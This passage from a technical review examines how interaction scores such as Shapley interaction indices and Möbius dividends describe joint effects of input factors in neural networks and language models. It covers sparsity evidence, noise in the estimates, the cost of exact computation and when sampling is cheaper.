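This measure can mislead because it takes the absolute value after averaging over backgrounds. With 12 factors, a pair has one background of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. If a table is filled with independent random numbers, the pair's joint effects on different backgrounds are also independent, because no two use the same entry. Their average over 252 backgrounds is typically about a sixteenth of the size of a single joint effect. Pure noise would therefore show a bottleneck, even though its individual joint effects are equally strong at every background size.

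A gradual change of sign has the same result. Suppose a pair among ten factors has a dividend of 20, and each of the eight groups of three that contain it has a dividend of −5. Then I_t is 20 − 5t, which falls from 20 to −20 and passes through zero at t = 4. Its absolute value is high at both ends and low in the middle, although no group larger than three contributes.

Deng and colleagues' theoretical explanation also depends on averaging. They assume that training pushes individual joint effects in random directions, with a mean of zero, and derive that the strength of learning at size t is proportional to

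(n − t − 1) / [ n(n − 1) · √(n − 2 choose t) ]

The square root comes from averaging that many independent effects, so the theorem explains why the averages are weak in the middle, but not why any individual joint effect would be weak. With 256 patches, the formula makes the strength at t = 127 about 10³⁸ times smaller than at t = 0. Deng and colleagues used a smaller n to match their measured curves, arguing that a network's features have fewer effective dimensions than the image has patches.

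Their training experiments show that the dip is avoidable. Adding a term to the training loss strengthened the averages at medium sizes and barely changed accuracy. With the added term, AlexNet reached 86.65% on CIFAR-10 instead of 88.52%, and VGG-19 reached 53.36% on Tiny-ImageNet instead of 52.56%. Strengthening interactions on large backgrounds made networks easier to fool. It lowered a five-layer network's accuracy on census data from 38.22% to 7.31% under an attack that alters inputs to cause errors.

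Later papers from the same laboratory, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cite the bottleneck as a proven result, but their newer experiments mostly measure dividends and so don't test it. A direct test would take the absolute value of each joint effect before averaging over backgrounds. If the dip remained, that would be evidence that individual interactions are weaker there.

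### A simple rule with many dividends

Dividends can also make simple patterns hard to see. Take an OR rule for three factors, where the output is 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise:

| Group | Dividend | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| Each single factor | 1 | 1/3 |
| Each pair | −1 | −1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Two factors have a joint effect of −1 if the third is off and 0 if it is on, so the pair index of −1/2 is a fair summary of their redundancy. The dividend of 1 for all three factors is harder to interpret. It only corrects the sum to the required total of 1, since the single dividends add up to 3 and the pair dividends to −3, but it looks like a special gain from combining all three.

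Like the ten-word rule for film reviews, an OR rule for n factors gives all 2ⁿ − 1 groups a dividend of 1 or −1. The full set of indices is no shorter, because a group of s factors has an index of ±1/(n − s + 1), positive for odd s and negative for even s. The index is more informative for someone who reports only pairs, because each pair's index is −1/(n − 1), which approaches zero as more substitutes become available, while its dividend stays at −1.

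Whether a model needs many terms therefore depends on the kind of term. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) shows that a single AND of d factors has 2^d nonzero coefficients in the Fourier basis, where each term depends on whether an odd or even number of factors in a group is on. Conversely, a rule that gives 1 if an odd number of ten factors is on needs only a constant and one other Fourier term, but it has 1,023 nonzero dividends, the largest in magnitude being −512. *ProxySPEX* (2025) assumes that language models have few Fourier terms. Each Fourier term can contribute to the dividends of every subset of its group, so a model with few Fourier terms may still have many nonzero dividends.

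### Do trained networks have few large dividends?

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examined networks for tabular data, images and 3D shapes. They found about 20 to 80 large interactions per input, counting an interaction as large if its absolute value was more than 5% of the largest absolute value for the same input.

They also considered the objection that this might be "just a mathematical transformation", since any table of outputs can be written as a sum of dividends. Real patterns should recur across inputs and networks. In their tests, a list of 30 to 100 groups usually covered more than 60–80% of the large interactions in different inputs of the same category. Two networks trained for the same task shared about 50–95% of their large interactions, depending on the threshold, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen groups.

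This is good evidence that the dividends reflect something stable about the data and the task, although random groups are an easy comparison. With ten factors, two thirds of all groups have four to six members. If interactions with large dividends tend to involve fewer factors, they will overlap more than random groups for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use random groups of the same sizes. Li and Zhang also found that the overlap fell when they trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs.

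Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, extended the count to language models. They took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, chose ten words in each as factors, and again used the 5% threshold. They also derived an upper bound on the number of large dividends:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
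| Average number of large dividends | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Average upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Sentences where the average output rises with the number of words | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |

There are 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, so about 3–5% of them have a large dividend. But the threshold is relative, and one exceptionally large dividend can make hundreds of others count as small. Small dividends can still add up to a large index, as with the pair among ten factors and its 255 larger groups.

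### AND terms, OR terms and noise

Most newer counts use the AND–OR method, as Zheng and colleagues do. It divides each output into two parts so that the terms are as small as possible in total. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the calculation. The method first splits each output v(T) in half, and an optimizer then moves an adjustable amount γ_T from one half to the other. The AND terms are the dividends of one part. The OR terms are the dividends of the other part, calculated with "on" and "off" swapped and then reversed in sign.

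*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) reports the broadest results with this method. They tested image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of large terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and didn't vary much with model size. For ten factors, they compare this with 2,048 possible terms. The 1,024 AND terms alone can reproduce any table, so this comparison makes the result look twice as sparse as it should, although 79 out of 1,024 is still few.

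More convincingly, the 100 largest terms explained 99.7% of the variation in the outputs across all the masked inputs. This result doesn't depend on where one sets the threshold for a large term.

These results concern interactions among about ten selected factors. In the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divided a layer's feature map into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the strongest activation, and left the other 15 on throughout. An "empty" input still contained most of the image. The results don't measure how many large interactions there are among all 25 blocks, or among the hundreds of words in a long prompt.

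Two other papers give similar counts. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a usual number of 50 to 150 per prompt, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports about 50 per input.

Noise can make dividends look less sparse than they are. The dividend of a group of s factors combines 2^s outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, the dividend's error variance is 2^s times that of a single output, as Ren and colleagues note. If each output has a standard error of 1 point, a pair's dividend has a standard error of 2 points, and a ten-factor dividend has one of 32 points. With ten factors, a pair's Shapley interaction index has a standard error of only 0.34 points, because averaging over 256 backgrounds cancels most of the noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes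 how some versions of the AND–OR method keep noise out of the dividends by removing a small correction from each output before computing the terms. This is reasonable if the correction is noise, but it also gives the optimizer another way to produce a short list of terms.

### What the proof assumes

Ren and colleagues' upper bound requires three conditions. First, all dividends above some order M are zero. Second, the average output doesn't fall as more factors are turned on. Third, it doesn't drop too sharply as factors are turned off. Measured from the output on the empty input, the average with k factors on must be at least (k/l)^p times the average with l factors on, for any k ≤ l and some constant p. In the language models, p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The condition on M was weak in these tests because they set M = 9 for ten factors, which excludes only the dividend of the full set.

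The average outputs for each number of factors determine the sum of all dividends of each order, but not the individual dividends. The conditions therefore limit the sums. To get from a sum to a count, one has to know how much the positive and negative dividends cancel. Let A_k be the sum for order k, τ the threshold for a large dividend, and η_k the absolute value of A_k divided by the sum of the dividends' absolute values. Then

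number of large dividends of order k ≤ |A_k| / (τ · η_k)

If half the dividends are strongly positive and half strongly negative, η_k is close to zero and the bound is useless. In any table that meets the conditions, one can add 1,000 to the dividend of one group of three and subtract 1,000 from that of another. The average outputs don't change, so the conditions still hold. Repeating this with other groups can make hundreds of dividends large, so the three conditions alone don't imply sparsity. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case, in which their bound is much higher.

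The 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues replaces the conditions with two simpler ones, that the average output rises with the number of factors and that the rise is smooth. It still needs an estimate of the cancellation. The overall η they measured averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. These values are large enough for a useful bound, but they also mean that about 62% and 75% of the total strength cancels within orders. Opposite signs are therefore common in real networks, which is a good reason to be careful with averages.

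To find where the cancellation comes from, Lou and colleagues compared 15 open language models in pairs, counting an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. Shared interactions were mostly positive and involved fewer words, while those found in only one model tended to involve more words and largely cancelled. Lou and colleagues interpret the unshared ones as noise. Some may instead come from the fitting method, because several combinations of AND and OR terms can fit the same outputs about equally well, and the optimizer may pick a different one for each model.

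Ren and colleagues list cases that violate at least one of the conditions and can have many large dividends: random noise, OR rules over many factors, periodic functions, and tasks that depend on whether a count is odd or even. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR terms are only one way to represent what a network does, and that such a representation isn't fully equivalent to the network's true function.

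### Evidence from other groups

Kang and colleagues also report that many real-world functions have only a few large dividends, mostly for small groups. In several of their examples, a short list of dividends was up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms.

The situation is different when the factors are parts of the network. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, switched the residual blocks of two image classifiers on and off. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the input can still pass through when the correction is off. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and ResNet-34 has 16, few enough to run every combination and compute every dividend exactly.

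They used the squared dividends as a measure of strength and found that it peaked at order 5 for ResNet-18 and order 10 for ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, orders 4 to 6 had 71.6% of the total for the predicted class. This is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because a table of eight factors filled with random numbers would have an expected 71.7% in the same three orders. That happens because noise in a dividend grows with the size of the group, and there are many groups of medium size.

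The total's concentration in particular groups is more informative. For all 1,000 class scores together, the largest 64 of the 255 dividends in ResNet-18 accounted for 93.6% of the total, compared with about 60% if the scores were independent noise. But even the largest 128 preserved only 87.7% of the network's predictions. Yan and colleagues describe the dividends as concentrated but "not hard sparse". Each block changes the input of all later blocks, which makes large joint effects likely, so this doesn't contradict the results for words and image patches. But one shouldn't assume sparsity for a new kind of factor without checking.

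### Asking for the spread

A published index should come with the spread of the joint effects over backgrounds. For the earlier examples, it looks like this, with the standard deviation computed from the same weights as the index:

| Pair | Index | Lowest joint effect | Highest joint effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and worked example | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Task description and comment | −5 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
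| A and B in the prompt with cancellation | 0 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two people in the team of eleven (p = 0.1) | 0 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

If the researchers measured the full table, they can report the spread without further evaluations, because they already computed every joint effect to get the average. With many pairs, the averages I_t for each background size are a compact alternative, but researchers should report the lowest and highest values too, since effects can cancel among backgrounds of the same size.

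Part of the spread may be measurement error. A pair's joint effect combines four outputs, so a standard error of 1 point in each gives a spread of about 2 points even if the true effect is the same on every background. If the spread is clearly larger than noise in the outputs would produce, it helps to know which factor causes it. For A and B in the prompt with cancellation, reporting "20 without C and −20 with C" takes no more space than a mean and a standard deviation, and is far more useful to someone deciding what to put in the prompt.

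## What does exact computation cost for a small set of factors?

Exact interaction scores for n factors require 2ⁿ evaluations of the model, one for each coalition. The arithmetic on the results takes little compute, so almost all of the computation is running the model. Each additional factor doubles the number of evaluations. Three factors need 8, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million.

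### One index needs the whole table

The Shapley interaction index of a pair averages joint effects over 2^(n−2) backgrounds, and each joint effect combines four outputs. No two backgrounds share an output, so together they use 4 · 2^(n−2) = 2ⁿ outputs, which is every entry in the table. For the task description (A) and the worked example (B) in the three-part prompt, the index is

I(AB) = ½ · [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)] + ½ · [v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C)]

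Every output has a nonzero weight, so if even one is unknown, the index could have any value. Computing the exact index of a single pair therefore requires the whole table of outputs, but you can then use that table to compute the index of every other group without running the model again. The same is true of a single Shapley value.

A single dividend needs far fewer evaluations. The dividend of a group of s factors depends only on the 2^s outputs for its own subsets, so a pair needs four evaluations regardless of the total number of factors. The dividends of all 45 pairs among ten factors need 56 evaluations: the empty coalition, ten single factors and 45 pairs. Computing the dividends of all orders for ten factors requires evaluating all 1,024 coalitions.

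### From outputs to dividends in n passes

Computing every dividend from its own alternating sum takes 3ⁿ terms in total. The fast Möbius transform gets the same results with n · 2^(n−1) subtractions. It starts with a list of all the outputs and goes through the list once for each factor. In the pass for factor i, it takes every coalition that contains i and subtracts the current entry for the same coalition without i. For the three-part prompt, the passes are:

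| Parts switched on | Score v | After the pass for A | After the pass for B | After the pass for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The last column contains the dividends. The bottom row shows why this works. The first pass subtracts the score for B and C, leaving 20, which is what A adds when B and C are on. The second pass subtracts what A adds when only C is on, leaving 10, the joint effect of A and B with C on. The third pass subtracts their joint effect with C off, leaving −10, the three-way dividend. Each pass makes four subtractions, so there are twelve in all.

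The dividend formula then gives the index of a group S by adding up m(U) / (u − s + 1) over all groups U that contain S. With ten factors, a pair's sum has 256 terms, so all 45 pairs need 11,520 terms. Computing the indices of groups of all sizes takes 3ⁿ terms for n factors, which is 59,049 for ten factors and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

The integral form of the index reduces this work. For a fixed probability x, we go through the list of dividends once for each factor i, adding x times the entry of each coalition with i to the entry of the same coalition without i. After n passes, the entry for each group S is its expected joint effect when every outside factor is on with probability x. For twenty factors, this expected effect is a polynomial in x of degree at most 19, and standard Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly from ten values of x. The whole computation takes about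 105 million steps instead of 3.5 billion.

For small n, none of these savings matters much. The exact calculator in shapiq computes dividends with the plain alternating sums. For 14 factors, these sums have 4.8 million terms in total, while the fast transform needs 114,688 subtractions. Both are quick compared with running a language model 16,384 times.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Kim and Lee computed Faith-Shap scores up to order 3 in 25 milliseconds for 14 factors and in about 8 seconds for 20. Version 0.1.1 of shapiq took 2 seconds for 14 factors and ran out of memory at 16, because its exact Faith-Shap routine creates a matrix with 4ⁿ entries. These times evidently exclude the model evaluations, since they depend only on the number of factors and the order. Kim and Lee's method still needs the full table, which they say limits it to about 25 factors.

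### Time and money

Suppose that each evaluation runs a language model on a test of 100 questions, and that each question takes two seconds and costs one cent. An evaluation then takes 200 seconds and costs one dollar, so the number of evaluations is also the price in dollars:

| Factors | Evaluations | Subtractions for all dividends | Time for the evaluations, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
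| 3 | 8 | 12 | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 1.8 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 1,024 | 14 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 2.4 days |
| 15 | 32,768 | 245,760 | 76 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 6.6 years |

Running many evaluations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost. At these prices, most research groups can afford exact computation for eight factors but not for fifteen.

The shapiq documentation gives 5 to 14 players as an example of a feasible range, which means 32 to 16,384 evaluations. That is reasonable for a small model on one's own computer, but the practical limit depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. In their study of image classifiers, Yan and colleagues ran 2.56 million evaluations to cover all 256 block combinations of ResNet-18 on 10,000 images, and 65.5 million to cover all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34 on 1,000 images. Each image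 has its own table of outputs and its own dividends, so the number of evaluations is 2ⁿ multiplied by the number of cases to explain.

### Noise in exact scores

The values v(S) may contain measurement error even when the arithmetic is exact. If v(S) is a success rate on 100 questions, another 100 questions would give a slightly different rate, and this error carries over to the interaction scores.

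Suppose each output has an independent error with variance σ². The dividend of s factors combines 2^s outputs, so its variance is 2^s · σ². *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) proves this for normally distributed errors, but it holds for any independent errors with equal variances. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) gives the rule for unequal variances, where the dividend's variance is the sum of the variances of the outputs involved.

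For the Shapley interaction index of a pair, the joint effect on each background has variance 4σ². Errors on different backgrounds are independent, because they share no outputs. There are (n − 2 choose t) backgrounds of size t, and each has weight 1 / [(n − 1) · (n − 2 choose t)]. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives

Var I(ij) = 4σ² / (n − 1)² · Σ_{t=0}^{n−2} 1 / (n − 2 choose t)

With eight factors, the sum is 2.52 and the variance is about 0.21σ². The Banzhaf interaction index gives each of the 64 backgrounds the same weight, so its variance is 4σ²/64 = 0.0625σ², the lowest possible for any average over all backgrounds. A success rate of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the last column uses this value for σ:

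| Score, with eight factors | Variance | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of a pair | 4σ² | 10 |
| Shapley interaction index of a pair | 0.21σ² | 2.3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index of a pair | 0.0625σ² | 1.25 |
| Dividend of all eight factors | 256σ² | 80 |

The dividend of all eight factors is useless at this level of noise, since a success rate can only range from 0 to 100.

The empty and full backgrounds account for about 80% of the variance of a pair's Shapley interaction index because each has a weight of 1/7, so repeating measurements there is efficient. Measuring their eight coalitions four times each instead of once reduces the variance from 0.21σ² to 0.08σ² with 24 extra evaluations. Measuring all 256 coalitions twice would take 256 extra evaluations and reduce the variance only to 0.10σ².

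Success rates don't all have the same variance. For a true rate p and r questions, the variance is p(1 − p)/r, which is largest at 50%. If the scores for the prompt are percentages of 100 questions, with different questions for each version of the prompt, the results are:

- the dividend of A and B is 20, with a standard error of 7.1
- the index of A and B is 15, with a standard error of 5.2
- the dividend of all three parts is −10, with a standard error of 10.3

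These data would not show whether the three-way dividend is really negative. Reducing its standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,700 questions for each of the eight versions.

Using the same questions for every version usually helps, because a question that is equally hard under every version lowers all the scores by the same amount, which cancels in any joint effect. Sharing questions also means the errors are not independent across versions, so one should compute the joint effect for each question and take the standard error from the spread across questions.

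But shared errors don't always cancel. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) describes a test in which experimenters added random noise to a network's input before masking it, so that all masked versions had the same noise. The variance of the dividends still grew roughly exponentially with their order.

### The full factorial experiment

Statisticians call an experiment with every combination of n two-level factors a full 2ⁿ factorial experiment. It produces the same table as an exact calculation of interaction scores, but the usual analysis of that table gives different numbers.

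The main effect of a factor is the mean output with the factor on, minus the mean output with it off. For A, this is 32.5 − 15 = 17.5, which is A's Banzhaf value. The interaction contrast of a pair is the mean output when both or neither are on, minus the mean when exactly one is on. For A and B, this is 27.5 − 20 = 7.5, half their Banzhaf interaction index. In general, the contrast for a group of s factors is its Banzhaf index divided by 2^(s−1), so comparing a factorial analysis with Banzhaf interaction scores requires multiplying each contrast by 2^(s−1).

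Every contrast uses all the outputs with equal weight, so its variance is 4σ²/2ⁿ for a group of any size. With eight factors, the contrast for all eight has a variance of only σ²/64, while their dividend has a variance of 256σ². The contrast is the dividend divided by 128, so the effect and its standard error shrink by the same factor, and the contrast is no more reliable than the dividend.

Definitions of interaction also vary within this field. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a factorial experiment on prompts with three factors (format, persona and urgency) at three levels each, for 27 conditions. Its three-way term is the output of the full combination minus the baseline and the effect of each factor measured alone. For our prompt, this would give 60 − 0 − 10 − 20 − 0 = 30, although the three-way dividend is −10. The term also includes the dividends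 of all the pairs, so a large value doesn't show that the three factors have an interaction beyond the pairwise ones.

Statisticians often test only some of the possible combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, using the 16 of 32 combinations that have one, three or all five changes switched on, and trained each with two random seeds. In this selection, any two changes are both on or both off exactly when an odd number of the other three are on. The contrast for the pair is therefore the same calculation as the contrast for the other three, and its result mixes the two effects, which statisticians call aliasing.

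If three-way and higher effects are negligible, the half table is enough to estimate the pair interactions. On that assumption, Sengupta found that the gains were mostly additive. The three most useful changes reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.098, 0.051 and 0.037 on average, while the largest pair contrast was 0.012. Repeating the runs reduced the noise but could not separate the pair interactions from the higher-order effects they are aliased with. The half table also omits all combinations with zero or two changes, so it can't give any pair's dividend without further assumptions.

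*TCARD* (2026) reduces the number of runs further by screening 15 prompt components using only prompts with exactly three of them, of which there are 455, instead of all 32,768 combinations. This design can compare components with one another, but it can't measure joint effects directly, because measuring one requires comparing prompts with different numbers of components.

### Every combination of five agent components

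Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five optional components for a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of instructions in the prompt. For the main table, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions under each combination. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The value v was an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. With up to four reasoning steps per question, the table took up to 12,800 model calls.

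The score was 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tool use alone and 0.210 with all five. The exact Shapley values range from 0.177 for tool use to −0.029 for planning. However, turning off tool use also removes the prompt's instruction for submitting a final answer.

The most striking interaction is a dividend of 0.175 for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection together. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls it exploratory. There are several reasons for caution:

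- The full table gives a dividend of −0.177 when we add memory to this group. With memory on and planning off, the joint effect of the three components is therefore close to zero. Their Shapley interaction index, which averages over all four backgrounds, is about 0.10.
- Part of the effect seems to be chance. With tools on, structured reasoning and reflection have a joint effect of 0.126 in the main table, which comes from one random seed. Liu repeated these four combinations with ten seeds, and the averages give only 0.045.
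- The equivalent table for the larger Llama-3.1-70B gives a three-way dividend of −0.05.

Liu also fits a regression with one term per component and no interactions. It explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But this good fit is weak evidence about how the other four components combine, because whether tool use is on explains about 86% of the variation by itself. In Liu's results, some components lower the score in one combination and raise it in another.

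### Exact shortcuts

If every dividend above some order k is zero, the values of the coalitions with at most k factors determine the whole table. For ten factors and k = 2, that takes 56 evaluations instead of 1,024. When k = 2, a pair's interaction index equals its dividend, and a factor's Shapley value is its own dividend plus half the sum of the dividends of the pairs that contain it.

For the prompt, this shortcut would use every score except the one for the full prompt. It would predict a full-prompt score of 70 instead of the actual 60, and an index of 20 for A and B instead of 15. Measuring the full coalition too tests the assumption with one extra measurement, though a correct prediction doesn't prove it. For example, in the earlier four-part prompt, the dividends of 20 for ABC and −20 for ABD cancel, so the prediction is exactly right even though the assumption is false. The assumption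 fits the blocks of ResNet-18 poorly, since Yan and colleagues found that dividends up to order 3 made up only about 14% of the total squared strength there. The shortcut also doesn't average out noise, so the variance of a pair's score is 4σ² however many factors there are.

Knowing how the factors depend on one another can reduce the number of evaluations without limiting the interaction order. If we know that the comment (C) has no effect without the worked example (B), then C alone must score the same as the empty prompt, and A with C must score the same as A alone. Two of the eight evaluations are therefore unnecessary. *HiveMind* (2025) uses this idea for a system of seven language-model agents, some of which need the output of others. Skipping the coalitions that can't produce a final output cuts the evaluations from 128 to 49. The Shapley values are still exact, provided the dependencies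 are right and each skipped coalition has a known value.

When each evaluation includes training a model, training may be the step to reduce. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats sources of training data as the factors. It trains one model for each of the n sources, then uses these models to reconstruct the scores for every combination of sources. The method still has to evaluate 2ⁿ combinations, but it trains only n models instead of 2ⁿ. The reconstruction is exact only if training finds the ideal solution, so in practice the results are approximate.

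Some models have a structure that avoids the 2ⁿ evaluations. Kim and Lee point out that computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and no known method is fast for every model. Decision trees are an exception. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which contains the output.

If "off" means a fixed baseline value, the model reaches a given leaf when p particular factors are on and q others are off. The remaining factors don't matter for that leaf. Let c be the output at the leaf, and let S be a group whose members are all among these p + q factors, with k of them among the q that must be off. On the diagonal, the integral for the Shapley interaction index has a simple solution, and the leaf contributes

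c · (−1)^k · (p − s + k)! (q − k)! / (p + q − s + 1)!

to the index of S. For any other group, it contributes nothing. Adding up the contributions of all the leaves gives the exact index, so the work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions.

The film-review classifier with the ten-word OR rule is a simple example. It outputs 1 unless all ten words are off. The constant 1 has no effect on the scores, so the rule reduces to a single leaf with c = −1, p = 0 and q = 10. For a pair of words, s = k = 2, and the formula gives −8!/9! = −1/9, as before. Computing the same index from dividends takes 256 terms.

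Tensor networks, which represent a large table as a product of many small ones, also allow exact computation. Heidari and colleagues compute a pair's index with 4(n − 1) runs of the tensor network, or 76 for twenty factors. A tensor network can be run with factors partly on, so the method uses n − 1 points on the diagonal, where all the other factors are on to the same degree. At each point it runs the network with the pair in each of its four on/off combinations. These runs are enough to determine the polynomial that the index integrates. Any other kind of model must first have a tensor network fitted to it, and the scores are exact only for that network.

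## When is sampling worth it?

Sampling is worth it when it can reach the accuracy we need with fewer evaluations than the 2ⁿ in the full table. This is practically never possible with three factors and nearly always possible with twenty. In between, it depends on how much the joint effects vary across backgrounds, how many scores we want and how noisy the outputs are.

### Drawing backgrounds at random

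The Shapley interaction index is the expected joint effect when we draw a background size and then a random set T of that size, so we can estimate it by averaging Δ_S v(T) over repeated draws. Each draw requires measuring 2^s outputs. If D is the standard deviation of the joint effect over backgrounds, the average of R draws has a standard error of D/√R, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

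For the task description (A) and the worked example (B), each draw gives 20 or 10 with equal chance, so D is 5. Reaching a standard error of 1 point takes 25 draws, or 100 evaluations if we measure every output afresh. The full table takes eight evaluations and gives the exact average, 15. Storing the outputs avoids most of this waste, because we have the full table once both backgrounds have come up and can then stop drawing.

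With twenty factors, 400 draws for one pair take at most 1,600 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 for the full table, and the standard error is a twentieth of D. If we store the outputs, we need only about 1,360 evaluations, because small and large backgrounds come up repeatedly and about 340 of the 400 are distinct.

### Where the costs cross

The number of factors does not appear in the standard error, while the cost of the full table doubles with each factor. Suppose we want q scores for groups of s factors, each with a standard error of at most ε, and estimate each one separately. Sampling is cheaper if

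q · 2^s · (D/ε)² < 2ⁿ

or, taking logarithms,

n > s + log₂ q + 2 · log₂(D/ε)

Wanting twice as many scores raises the threshold by one factor, and halving the tolerated error raises it by two. For pairs, the smallest numbers of factors at which sampling is cheaper are:

| Tolerated standard error | Draws per pair | One pair | All pairs, estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/5 | 25 | 7 | 13 |
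| D/10 | 100 | 9 | 16 |
| D/20 | 400 | 11 | 18 |
| D/50 | 2,500 | 14 | 22 |

The last column is so much higher because the full table gives all the pair scores at once, while simple sampling needs separate evaluations for each one. Estimators that reuse evaluations across scores can lower the values in that column.

We rarely know D in advance, and a few trial draws can be misleading. For example, if the OR rule from the film-review classifier had twenty words, two of them would have a joint effect of −1 on the empty background and 0 on every other. Twenty trial draws have a 34% chance of missing the empty background, in which case the estimates of the index and the spread are both zero. It is safer to measure the empty and full backgrounds first, which takes eight evaluations for a pair, and to sample only the sizes in between.

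Sampling can also be worthwhile with few factors if we only want an average over many cases. For 1,000 prompts with ten parts each, the full tables take 1,024,000 evaluations. Sampling one random background per prompt takes 4,000 for a given pair. If the joint effects have a standard deviation of 20 points over prompts and backgrounds, the average has a standard error of 0.63 points. But we can learn almost nothing about any single prompt from these data.

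### Noisy outputs

If each output has an independent error with variance σ², a single draw for a pair has variance D² + 4σ², because it combines four outputs. A success rate of 50% measured on 100 questions has σ = 5 points. With that error, the index of A and B needs 125 draws, or 500 evaluations, for a standard error of 1 point. Without it, 100 evaluations would be enough.

With noise, the full table is no longer exact either. Measuring it once gives the index with a standard error of 7.1 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 50 rounds, or 400 evaluations. Noise therefore narrows the relative gap between the two methods. Sampling needs 500 evaluations and the full table 400, compared with 100 and 8 without noise.

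With more factors, anyone measuring the full table should repeat each coalition roughly in proportion to its weight in the index. Reaching a standard error of ε then takes about 16σ²/ε² evaluations, or 2ⁿ if that is more, while sampling takes 16σ²/ε² + 4D²/ε². If averaging out the noise already takes more evaluations than there are coalitions, we may as well measure them all. With D and σ both at 5 points and ε at 1, sampling a single pair takes fewer evaluations than the full table once there are nine factors, compared with seven when there is no noise.

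Noise also makes storing outputs less useful, because every draw that reuses a stored output includes the same error. A background that comes up again therefore needs fresh measurements.

### Using each evaluation more than once

Permutation sampling switches the factors on in a random order and computes the joint effect of every pair of neighbours in that order. In the order A, B, C, the neighbours A and B have an empty background, and B and C have A as their background. Switching the factors on produces the coalitions ∅, A, AB and ABC, and the joint effects also require B and AC. These six evaluations give two joint effects, 20 and 10, while separate draws would take eight. For larger n, with the empty and full coalitions stored, permutation sampling halves the number of evaluations compared with separate draws.

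SHAP-IQ, from 2023, uses every evaluation for every score. It treats the index as one long weighted sum of outputs and samples the terms. If P(T) is the probability of drawing coalition T, p(T∖S) is the weight of the background T∖S in the index, and m is the number of evaluations, the estimate is

Î(S) = (1/m) · Σ_T (−1)^(s − |S∩T|) · v(T) · p(T∖S) / P(T)

where the sum runs over the sampled coalitions. The disadvantage is that the outputs no longer cancel within each draw. In the index of A and B, every output has a weight of ½ or −½. If we draw the eight coalitions with equal probability, each draw contributes the score times 4 or −4, so the contributions range from −160 to 240. They average 15, but their standard deviation is 128, compared with 5 for the joint effects. A standard error of 1 point would take about 16,400 evaluations. If every score were 35 points higher, the index would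 stay the same and the standard deviation would rise to 250.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) work out how this error grows. If all coalition sizes are equally likely and no output exceeds M in absolute value, the variance is at most of the order of M² · n^(s−1)/m for groups of s ≥ 2 factors, and M² · (log n)/m for single factors. The variance can grow this fast even for a constant value function, which has no interactions.

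SVARM-IQ (2024) reduces the error by sorting coalitions into strata by size and by which members of S they contain. It averages within each stratum and then combines the averages, so differences between strata no longer add to the error. For A and B in the prompt, each stratum contains a single coalition, so eight evaluations give exactly 15.

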